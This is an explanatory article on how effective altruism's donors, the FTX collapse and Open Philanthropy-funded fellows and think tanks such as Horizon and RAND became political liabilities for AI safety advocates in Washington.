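# Effective altruism ties and the "doomer" label as political liabilities in Washington

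## Effective altruism, its money and the AI debate in Washington

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their time and money. Its donors paid for much of the early research on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, and many of the groups that now warn Washington about those risks have taken that money or hired people from the movement. From 2022 on, reporters, rival companies, campaign committees and eventually the Trump administration held these ties against the groups, often calling them "doomers". It is easy to show that opponents have used the ties, but harder to say how much this has hurt the groups, because they also ask for rules that a rich industry dislikes and would have met resistance even without the ties or the label.

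### From malaria nets to AI

Effective altruism began as a movement about charity. In 2009, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think most effective (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Evaluators compared programs by lives saved per dollar, which favored cheap measures in poor countries, such as bed nets and vitamin A. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) gives the movement's shorthand for a good cause as "important, neglected, and tractable," meaning that the problem is large, few people are working on it, and more effort would help.

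AI passes that test if one grants a few premises. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. If AI poses even a modest risk of this kind, the stakes are enormous, and ten years ago so few people studied the problem that an extra dollar might have achieved a lot. The stakes are higher still for effective altruists who are also "longtermists", meaning that they treat the protection of future generations as a top priority (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The weak point is tractability, because nobody can count extinctions averted the way a malaria charity can estimate how many children survived because of its work. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, notes that funders of AI safety have to rely on indirect signs, which depend on the funders' own theories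 of how AI will develop.

The worry about AI is older than effective altruism. Campos and Schiff trace it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI first aimed to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. In 2005 it turned to the danger that such a system might kill everyone. The online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings became known as the rationalists. Effective altruists, who had more money and were less pessimistic, gained influence in the field from about 2015. They expected AI to improve gradually and thought its safety problems could be solved, so they saw sense in working with the companies building it. In 2017 their largest grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. People in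 the field still disagree about whether the grant sped up a dangerous race, as critics say, or whether OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and the grant bought some say over safety, as defenders reply. Campos and Schiff report that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the field's attention and money moved from technical research to policy, which is how effective altruism came to matter in Washington.

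Members' priorities shifted more slowly. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveys members on which causes deserve the most resources, and AI has risen in almost every round. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found global health clearly ahead of AI in 2015 and level with it by 2024, when 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health. More engaged members lean toward AI, and less engaged members toward global health and climate change. Some of the movement's institutions have gone further than its members. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put nearly all its new effort into AI and do less to build the wider EA community.

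### Effective altruists, AI safety advocates and doomers

One person can fit all three descriptions, and opponents often write as if everyone does. A donor who gives only to malaria charities is an effective altruist with no stake in AI policy. Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023 and cited the dangers of AI, is a prominent AI safety advocate who did not come to the subject through effective altruism. Yudkowsky, who expects AI to cause human extinction, belongs to the older rationalist circle. Olvera, who discovered effective altruism while serving as a diplomat in West Africa, writes that many newcomers to AI safety join because they care about AI, and that the field is becoming its own movement.

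"Doomer" is the loosest of the terms. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer for newcomers, distinguishes the belief that extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices from the belief that it is highly probable. The milder belief is common. In 2023 the heads of the top AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI holds the stronger belief, which is also the position of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Olvera calls the people who hold it a loud minority and says some of them sound more certain than they are in order to spur action. This is one insider's impression from conversations, without a count. Few people call themselves doomers, and TechTarget found the word used more often as a pejorative than as a self-description.

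In politics, the word "doomer" has a broader meaning. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI czar, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan made a similar point about "imminent AGI". Krishnan was disputing a forecast about how soon AGI will arrive, which a person can believe while expecting AI to turn out well. People who simply want regulation also get called doomers, including researchers in "AI ethics", who mostly study discrimination, surveillance and corporate power. Many of these researchers consider talk of extinction a distraction.

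Ties to the movement vary as much as beliefs do. A group may have taken money from EA donors, employ current or former members, or have hired someone who once worked at an organization that effective altruists founded. A think tank can have a large grant from EA donors but no effective altruists on its staff.

### Who the members are

Opponents like to cite the movement's own survey. In the 2024 round, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or center-left, 4.5% on the right or center-right, and 11.9% in the center, while 7.3% identified as libertarian. Forlini lists other figures that make the movement easy to caricature as an elite club: 68.8% of respondents were men, 75% were white, and their average age was 32.4. Of those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one of the world's top 25. A quarter were vegan. *EA Survey 2022*, the last round to include a question about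 religion, found that about 80% were atheist, agnostic or nonreligious.

The left-leaning share was higher then, at 76.6%. Part of the change since has been a drift toward the middle. Of 228 people who called themselves left in 2022 and answered again in 2024, 61 had moved to center-left. The 4.5%, fewer than a hundred people, is more awkward for a movement with business before a Republican administration.

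These figures describe 2,078 people around the world who chose to take the survey. Nobody knows the movement's true makeup, and less engaged members probably respond less often. The survey also isn't a sample of the people who lobby on AI in Washington, whose politics could differ from those of the respondents.

### The donors and their channels

Most of the money comes from one couple. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff. Its grants go through Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which describes itself in *Who We Are* as the foundation's outsourced staff. The arrangement grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator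 GiveWell, and Open Philanthropy became independent in 2017. Coefficient Giving also advises other donors, who supplied over $200 million in 2025.

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown very fast. Campos and Schiff put the total at $330 million by 2023. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. This one grantmaker accounts for most of effective altruism's financial shift toward AI. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) roughly estimates that about half of what Coefficient Giving moved in 2025 went to catastrophic risks, including pandemics as well as AI. Among all other EA-aligned funders and fundraisers, about a tenth went to catastrophic risks and some 70% to global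 health.

Tuna told Stanford PACS that the AI grants fund tests of what AI systems can do, journalism about those systems, safeguards (including think tanks' policy work), and a "talent pipeline" into government. The pipeline depends partly on fellowships, in which an outside organization pays someone to work in a congressional office or federal agency. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress this way since 1973. Fellowships give offices with few technical staff free expertise, but an obvious objection is that a fellow may help draft a bill on which the funder has a view. The program that comes up repeatedly in disputes over AI is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks and has had Open Philanthropy's support.

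Grants to think tanks work more slowly, by paying for researchers who write reports, brief staff and testify at hearings. A funder can shape the debate this way without dictating conclusions, by choosing researchers who already agree with it.

An advocacy group's legal form determines how much it may lobby, whether it may take part in elections and whether it must disclose its donors. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts, but it may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organization. It may lobby without limit and do some election work, provided that this is not its main activity. Its donors get no deduction, and it need not publish their names. Advocates often run one of each. InfluenceWatch, a conservative database of advocacy groups, identifies the Open Philanthropy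 Action Fund as the grantmaker's political arm. Super PACs work only on elections. They may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates, and they must report their donors. If the donor is a 501(c)(4), however, the report can omit the people who funded it.

### What opponents allege

An EA tie can attract at least five charges, and they differ in how much they have to do with AI policy.

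Critics also charge effective altruists with holding odd beliefs. Effective altruists do study unusual questions, such as the suffering of wild animals. Pedersen and Moss report that respondents to the 2024 survey leaned toward agreeing that there is more than a 10% chance that ants can feel something like pain. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". The charge has no bearing on whether an AI company should have to publish its safety tests, but it can make an official reluctant to be seen with the people who propose such a rule.

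The charge of hidden money is about disclosure, so it is strongest where a fellow's office or an expert's readers did not know who was paying, and weaker where the grant was public. A harsher version alleges astroturfing, in which a campaign looks grassroots but takes its money and direction from a few backers. Later questions about the movement's money became more pointed because of Sam Bankman-Fried, an EA donor whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 and who was convicted of fraud.

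The evidence for partisanship comes from the survey and Moskovitz's large gifts to Democratic campaigns. The accusation does the most damage when Republicans hold power, and it can be true of a donor but not of the group that took the grant.

Critics charge that AI safety rules would protect the companies that can afford to comply. They call this regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI before leaving to found Anthropic, and Time magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though Scribner notes that neither Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. These ties do not show that any particular bill would help Anthropic, which depends on the bill's text.

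The gravest accusation against effective altruists is that they are disloyal to the country. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. The practical argument for the accusation is that caution would let China win the race to advanced AI. The philosophical argument is that 80,000 Hours lists impartiality among its core values, and a strictly impartial altruist gives a stranger abroad the same weight as a fellow citizen. But many people in AI safety work on stopping China and others from getting around US export controls on chips, which is evidence against the accusation. The accusation is also hard to reconcile with the charge that effective altruists serve AI companies, since most of those companies are American, although an opponent can combine the two by arguing that one company's gain is the country's loss.

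### What a tie can cost

Accusing a group of having EA ties doesn't show that those ties damaged it. Ideally, one would compare groups that asked for the same thing at the same time, some with EA ties and some without, but such pairs are rare. Without that comparison, the evidence to look for depends on what the group may have lost.

- Lost access: fewer meetings, calls, invitations to testify and requests for advice from officials and their staff. It may be the most common loss and is the hardest to document, since an office seldom announces whom it has stopped calling. Most of the evidence is the recollection of people with a stake in the story.
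- Lost funding: donors who stay away, or grantmakers who drop a group as a liability. The total from EA donors has risen steeply while the attacks grew, so a loss of this kind would have to show up in particular groups or among donors outside the movement.
- Lost bills: a measure that dies, shrinks or meets a veto. The outcome is public, but industry lobbying, party control and the bill's own faults can each explain it.
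- Lost elections: a candidate who loses after opponents advertise the candidate's EA donors or connections. The advertisements show what a campaign thought would work, which is weaker evidence than a change in votes.
- Lost contracts: a government agency that cancels or withholds business from a company. Officials may have to give reasons in writing or in court, so motives are easier to examine here, though the stated reason need not be the real one.

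## The collapse of FTX in 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's best-known representative in Washington in 2021 and 2022. Scribner writes that he was the movement's standard bearer before his fraud conviction. He gave money to politicians of both parties, lobbied for spending on pandemic preparedness and funded research on AI safety. When FTX failed in November 2022, politicians had to explain why they had taken his money, and AI groups had to decide whether to return it.

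### The Bankman-Fried brothers' political operation

Bankman-Fried gave at least $40 million in political contributions over two years, mostly to Democrats, according to Schwartz (2023) in *FTX sends confidential letters to politicians, tells them to pay back $93M*. He was the party's second-biggest donor when FTX fell, according to Mollman (2022) in *Oops. Sam Bankman-Fried's implosion took down Democrats' second-biggest donor with it*. He also claimed to have given Republicans just as much through "dark money" groups so that reporters could not trace it to him. One in three members of Congress had received donations from FTX executives, according to a count by the news site CoinDesk that Schwartz cites.

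His main public cause was pandemic preparedness. His brother Gabe, a former trader and congressional aide, ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a 501(c)(4) that got almost all its money from Sam. In 2021 the brothers asked Congress for $30 billion to prevent future outbreaks. The American Prospect pointed out that this was less than 1% of the $3.5 trillion spending bill then under discussion, but that pandemic prevention had no popular constituency, which made it easy to cut. The bill soon contained nothing close to $30 billion for pandemic prevention, according to a Puck story excerpted on Election Law Blog. Senator Joe Manchin then sank the bill.

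Bankman-Fried was lobbying for his business at the same time. CryptoSlate reported in *White House says SBF meetings concerned pandemic prevention, not just crypto* that, after the collapse, the White House press secretary said his meetings there had covered both pandemic prevention and cryptocurrency. Discussing both made it easy, in hindsight, to see his philanthropy as cover for his business.

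The brothers divided their election work between two organizations. Guarding Against Pandemics vetted and endorsed candidates of both parties. Protect Our Future, a super PAC run by Democratic operatives and funded mostly by Bankman-Fried, then campaigned for some of the endorsed Democrats, according to NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused*. The endorsements were partly meant to gain influence. *Not just one bad apple*, White's review of the lawsuits that followed the collapse, quotes a spreadsheet in which Guarding Against Pandemics counted "several dozen candidates" who "are in congress and owe us favors."

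### Carrick Flynn's primary

Protect Our Future spent more on Carrick Flynn than on any other candidate. Flynn, a first-time candidate in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon, had worked on AI and disaster relief. His campaign told the Portland newspaper Willamette Week (2022) that the disaster work may have attracted Bankman-Fried.

The super PAC spent $11.4 million on Flynn, a record for a single PAC in a House primary. Willamette Week (2022) later found that the PAC had sent another $846,000 through Justice Unites Us, a super PAC whose stated mission was to support Asian Americans in politics, although Flynn is white. Federal reporting rules let Justice Unites Us withhold the source of the money until after the vote.

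The national party's role caused more anger. On April 4 Bankman-Fried gave $6 million to House Majority PAC, a leading Democratic super PAC, and within days the PAC began spending $1 million on Flynn. The liberal site Daily Kos, in *A major Democratic group sold out to a crypto billionaire*, reported that House Majority PAC had never before intervened in a primary like this one. The political arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which was backing state representative Andrea Salinas, was especially angry.

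Flynn conceded to Salinas on election night, trailing 41% to 19% in the early returns, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). His backers had spent $14 million, or more than $1,200 for each vote he received. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put much of the blame on Flynn, who hardly campaigned in the traditional sense, never tried to meet the mayor of the district's largest city and alienated environmentalists. Flynn was such a weak candidate that his loss doesn't show what voters thought of effective altruism. But the Puck story described "deep suspicion in Democratic circles" of Bankman-Fried's style of giving half a year before anyone outside FTX knew he was spending customers' money.

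### The fraud and the clawbacks

Bankman-Fried diverted billions of dollars of FTX customers' deposits to his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and used some for his own purchases. FTX ran out of money to meet withdrawals in November 2022 and filed for bankruptcy. A year later a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty of fraud and conspiracy, as the ABA Journal recounts in *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management*, and he got a 25-year sentence. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*. He had applied for a presidential pardon the same week.

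The managers of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover, or "claw back", money it gave away before it failed, even from people who did nothing wrong. In February 2023 FTX's new managers wrote to politicians and political groups asking for their donations back. They estimated that the company and its staff had given $93 million. By December 2024 they had recovered $14.5 million, according to The Defiant's *FTX Debtors Retrieve $14.5M of Political Donations*. House Majority PAC returned $6 million, the amount it had received just before it began spending on Flynn.

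The managers sued several groups that had not paid. Eight of the groups on White's list are Republican or conservative, and they had received about $31 million in FTX money, half of which went to One Nation. Bankman-Fried is therefore poor evidence that effective altruists are partisan Democrats, although most of the politicians who had to publicly return his money were Democrats.

The FTX Examiner (2024), appointed by the bankruptcy court to review the various investigations, reported that the estate's lawyers had also written to more than 300 nonprofits, which together had received over $200 million. The lawyers collected about $70 million from more than 50 of them without going to court. Some of the grants had come from bank accounts in which FTX mixed its customers' money with its own. Investigators found no evidence that Gabe Bankman-Fried knew customers' deposits had paid for the donations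 to Guarding Against Pandemics, and most grantees had much weaker ties to the company than he did.

### AI groups that took FTX money

Many of Bankman-Fried's grants for AI came from the FTX Future Fund, which started in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). AI accounted for 76 of these but only $20 million, less than the fund spent on biological and other catastrophes ($30 million) or on effective altruism itself ($34 million). The fund also gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and typically reviewed and approved their choices within 72 hours.

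In November the fund's entire team resigned, saying it believed the fund could not honor grants it had committed to. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, puts the unpaid grants at about $160 million. That is more than the fund had awarded by June, so it should be treated as a rough guess. Some people had already left jobs or turned down other offers so they could work on projects the grants were meant to fund, and Open Philanthropy later spent $753,162 helping individual grantees change course.

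Few of the AI grants that the fund described in June had much to do with Washington. Ought received $5 million to build a research assistant based on a language model, and Cornell University received $1.5 million for theoretical work on making AI systems behave as intended. AI Impacts got up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of AI researchers. The clearest exception was a $1 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists for a researcher and an assistant to work on AI policy and high-skill immigration for three years.

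The Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction, received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022. In October 2023, FTX's bankruptcy estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the center's records, saying the center had not responded to its requests for a voluntary accounting, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*.

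The Alignment Research Center, another safety nonprofit, had spent little of its $1.25 million FTX grant. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), it said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and by 2024 it had returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs. It could afford to do so because Open Philanthropy had given it the same amount in November 2022. The center acknowledged that the choice was harder for groups that had already spent their grants and had poorer prospects of raising more.

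Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, reached a settlement with FTX's estate. Its British arm returned $4.2 million, according to a regulator's report quoted by habryka, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Anthropic received by far the largest sum, but as an investment. FTX bought a stake for $500 million, and in March 2024 its estate sold Anthropic holdings worth more than $880 million, helping to repay FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025).

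### What the public, the members and Washington noticed

Most Americans could not hold FTX's collapse against effective altruism because they had never heard of the movement. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Of these, 12% claimed to know the term "effective altruism," but 8% claimed to know "Globally Neutral Advocacy," which the researchers had invented. After asking people to explain effective altruism, the researchers estimated that only 1% to 2% knew what it meant. By comparison, 16% had heard of FTX and 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried.

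Among people who knew of effective altruism, 65% to 70% viewed it favorably and 20% to 28% unfavorably. Those who had also heard of FTX rated it lower, averaging 4.4 against 5.6 among the people who best understood the term. The scandal may explain the gap, but 1% of the sample is only about 56 people, and those who follow financial news may differ from the rest in other ways.

Students rarely linked effective altruism to FTX either. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a compilation of surveys from the first months after the collapse, covers 233 students who had heard of effective altruism. Only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what the term meant or where they had heard it.

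Members of the movement reacted much more strongly to the collapse. In December 2022, more than 30% of respondents to a Rethink Priorities survey said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. Of 951 members who rated their satisfaction with the community both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score afterward and 4% a higher one. A year later, average satisfaction was 6.77 out of 10, down from 6.99 shortly after the collapse, according to *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024).

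None of these surveys sampled congressional staff, officials or political reporters, whose opinions matter most for access. The compilation mentions claims that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. It calls these claims plausible, though one author guessed that effective altruists in policy were overestimating how much outsiders cared.

Politicians had more reason than ordinary voters to pay attention, because nearly 200 elected officials had taken contributions from Bankman-Fried, according to Fortune (2023). After the collapse, some gave the money to charity, and others set it aside in case the estate demanded it. Staff in those offices would remember his name and might hesitate to meet a group backed by another rich effective altruist. Groups could plausibly have lost access this way, but this is hard to document, and the alarm may have been brief. In October 2023,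 when Bankman-Fried was on trial in New York, Fortune described the capital as watching "with barely concealed relief."

### Bankman-Fried's name in later stories about AI

Bankman-Fried is useful to reporters who have to explain effective altruism in a sentence, because readers may have heard of him. In *Hard Numbers*, a news roundup from the time of his trial, Nover called him "a devotee of effective altruism" when reporting his gift to the Center for AI Safety. Politico published its articles on AI fellows in Congress in 2023, while the scandal was still recent. David Sacks still named him in November 2025 as a backer of what Sacks called the "Doomer Industrial Complex," and Scribner's explainer mentioned him in September 2026.

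Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps organizations concerned with existential risk from AI. As Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Weiss-Blatt argues that these organizations get much of their money from a small circle of donors who have together spent more than $1 billion. The circle includes Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. But Weiss-Blatt identifies Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor. The Future Fund's AI grants were small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that Open Philanthropy had spent by 2023.

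Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave grants to the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center and other groups, and he invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy shared his philosophy and some of his grantees, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. The Horizon Institute's documented tie is to Open Philanthropy, so critics who invoke FTX against its fellows need evidence of a separate FTX grant. A group founded after November 2022 cannot have received an FTX grant, though it may employ people who were once supported by one.

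## Press reports on funded fellows and think tanks

In October 2023, less than a year after FTX collapsed, Politico began a series of articles on Open Philanthropy, a larger source of EA money in Washington than FTX had been. The articles, by technology reporter Brendan Bordelon, ran through December and covered Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks and to a program that puts AI specialists in government offices. Members of Congress and conservative news outlets have drawn on the series ever since.

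### Horizon fellows in Congress

The series began on October 13 with Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. That year, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

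Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation for majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a license to develop advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

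The fellows worked in much the same offices that anyone hoping to shape an AI bill would have chosen, but what they did there is less clear. Open Philanthropy's website listed "drafting legislation" among their tasks, and at least two of them appeared in photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI. But Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on matters arising from a law Congress had already passed. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Bordelon did not identify any bill provision that a fellow had written.

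Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that the advice would lead to a licensing system whose demands only some companies could meet, entrenching the leading firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had ties to Open Philanthropy's circle. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, for example, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare small developers, whose systems are less dangerous. Each argument holds at a different stage of a company's growth, because a high threshold exempts a startup at first but requires it to get a license once it tries to catch up with the leaders. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which does not fit the idea that the fellows were there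 to get Anthropic the rules it wanted.

Raji also complained that talk of extinction would draw attention away from the harms AI was already doing, such as bias and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, agreed, and feared that Congress would legislate on AI once and then lose interest. The early criticism of the fellows thus came largely from people who wanted more regulation of AI companies.

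### Who may pay for government staff

Outside organizations can legally pay people who work in government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, other governments and certain nonprofits. Under the regulations in the eCFR, a nonprofit can qualify if one of its main functions is to offer governments advice, research, education or similar services. An agency head may make an assignment for up to two years. The agency can pay all, part or none of the salary, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, which makes them hard for outsiders to count.

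Bordelon wrote that the act also covers fellows on Capitol Hill, but the regulations deal with federal agencies, and the House and Senate have their own rules for fellows.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. That would rule out many fellowships, since people tend to fund AI fellows because they care about AI policy. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows came from. Horizon already disclosed some of this by listing fellows and their placements on its website, where Bordelon found several of them. But someone who met a fellow in a Senate office would not necessarily know who funded Horizon.

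Bordelon reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023) that AI companies were paying for fellows too. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had just placed six AI fellows in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia covered about 35% of the program's funding, and Horizon contributed $150,000. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, had proposed the idea to the association's chief executive over dinner in July, and the fellows started in October. Heinrich and Rounds each took one in addition to their Horizon fellows. The association said the companies had no say in who was chosen or where they went.

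TechCongress, which had sent nearly 100 fellows to Congress since 2016, was stricter about funding and specialization. It started with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman but had since given up corporate funding, and it avoided fellowships devoted to a single technology. Its founder, Travis Moore, regarded an applicant who wanted to work only on AI as a red flag. Horizon fell between TechCongress and AAAS. It recruited specialists in AI and biotechnology, and its main backer had strong views on both, but that backer was a philanthropy with a less direct commercial stake in the rules than the companies behind the AAAS fellows.

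Congress relies on all these programs because it has few experts of its own. In 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology for more than two decades. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that the office cost $22 million a year when it closed and that briefings from AI companies now help fill the gap. A congressional office that turned away a Horizon fellow might therefore become more dependent on company lobbyists. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said he hoped Congress would one day have enough permanent experts to make such fellowships unnecessary.

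### Horizon's claim to independence

Zwetsloot told Bordelon that Horizon did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, even when Horizon's founders were still its consultants.

The denial about screening is hard to reconcile with an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which said the program would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also said the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview. The wording suggests that the funder had a certain kind of applicant in mind, though people can be interested in a risk without believing it is likely.

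Horizon's account of placement is more convincing than Venkatasubramanian's description of "planting various people in various places." According to its call for 2027 applicants, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), fellows decide which hosts to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interviews. The host then directs the fellow's work. A senator's office interviews a fellow and can say no, so Horizon's power lies mainly in choosing whom the offices get to interview.

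Zwetsloot said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but he did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of its funding still came from there. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, nearly all the grant money listed for that year, according to grant records compiled by Grantable, a fundraising database. Horizon may have made its own decisions about fellows, but it depended on Moskovitz and Tuna for funding.

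### RAND and Biden's AI order

Bordelon's most consequential reporting concerned RAND, a research organization that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House after serving as founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, and Matheny could spend both grants at his discretion.

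In April, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for AI licensing to members of a rival philanthropic network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made that request because the plan was not final. The email is the best evidence in the series that someone in the network wanted to keep advocacy out of sight, although the plan was unlikely to stay secret for long after Alstott had shown it to so many people.

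In December, Bordelon reported that RAND staff had also helped write Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October. Senator Ted Cruz summarized Bordelon's findings in a letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He wrote that RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress the month before. RAND said its part was to make initial recommendations for some provisions. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, quoted an AI researcher who told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" by recommending key provisions.

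The drafts show that RAND influenced the order, but not that Open Philanthropy's money changed RAND's advice. Matheny was a prominent effective altruist long before the grants. He and Alstott had also both worked in the White House, so officials had reasons to consult them that had nothing to do with Moskovitz. The grants probably let people who already held these views do more work on them.

In an interview with Schreckinger (2023), *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Bordelon described an indirect form of influence. He said that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions to its funding beyond the topic to be studied. But he argued that think tanks found the money hard to refuse, and that experts who doubted the importance of existential risk became reluctant to say so on the record. Bordelon had also obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees voiced concern about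 the organization's AI work. But Marek Posard, a RAND sociologist who thought the ideological debate unhelpful, told VentureBeat that RAND's diversity of thought would defeat anyone who tried to push an agenda there.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so RAND's clearest success lasted less than 15 months.

### An "epic infiltration"

At the end of December 2023, Bordelon's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* turned from the movement's grants to its culture. A biosecurity researcher, who asked for anonymity to avoid trouble with EA-linked funders, called effective altruists' arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration." Others described a group house for young effective altruists, a taste for polyamory and a habit of going by three initials, like Sam Bankman-Fried (SBF). Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement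 a "cult."

"Infiltration" seems too strong a word for applying for jobs and grants. The claims about money deserve more attention than the gossip. Several researchers asked not to be named because their organizations received funds from EA-linked donors. Connell, who used to work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said her superiors there pressed researchers to emphasize catastrophic risks to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large biological threats began long before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to work on existential risks. This is one former employee's word against her employer's, but the center could have worked on such threats for years and still adjusted its emphasis to please a funder.

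The movement's defenders thought critics were overlooking the substance of its concerns. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, said effective altruists deserved credit for spotting the importance of AI years before Washington did. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, noted that people had once dismissed the organization's work on pandemics as speculative too. He argued that data on catastrophes that have not happened will always be scarce, but that this does not make concern about them unfounded.

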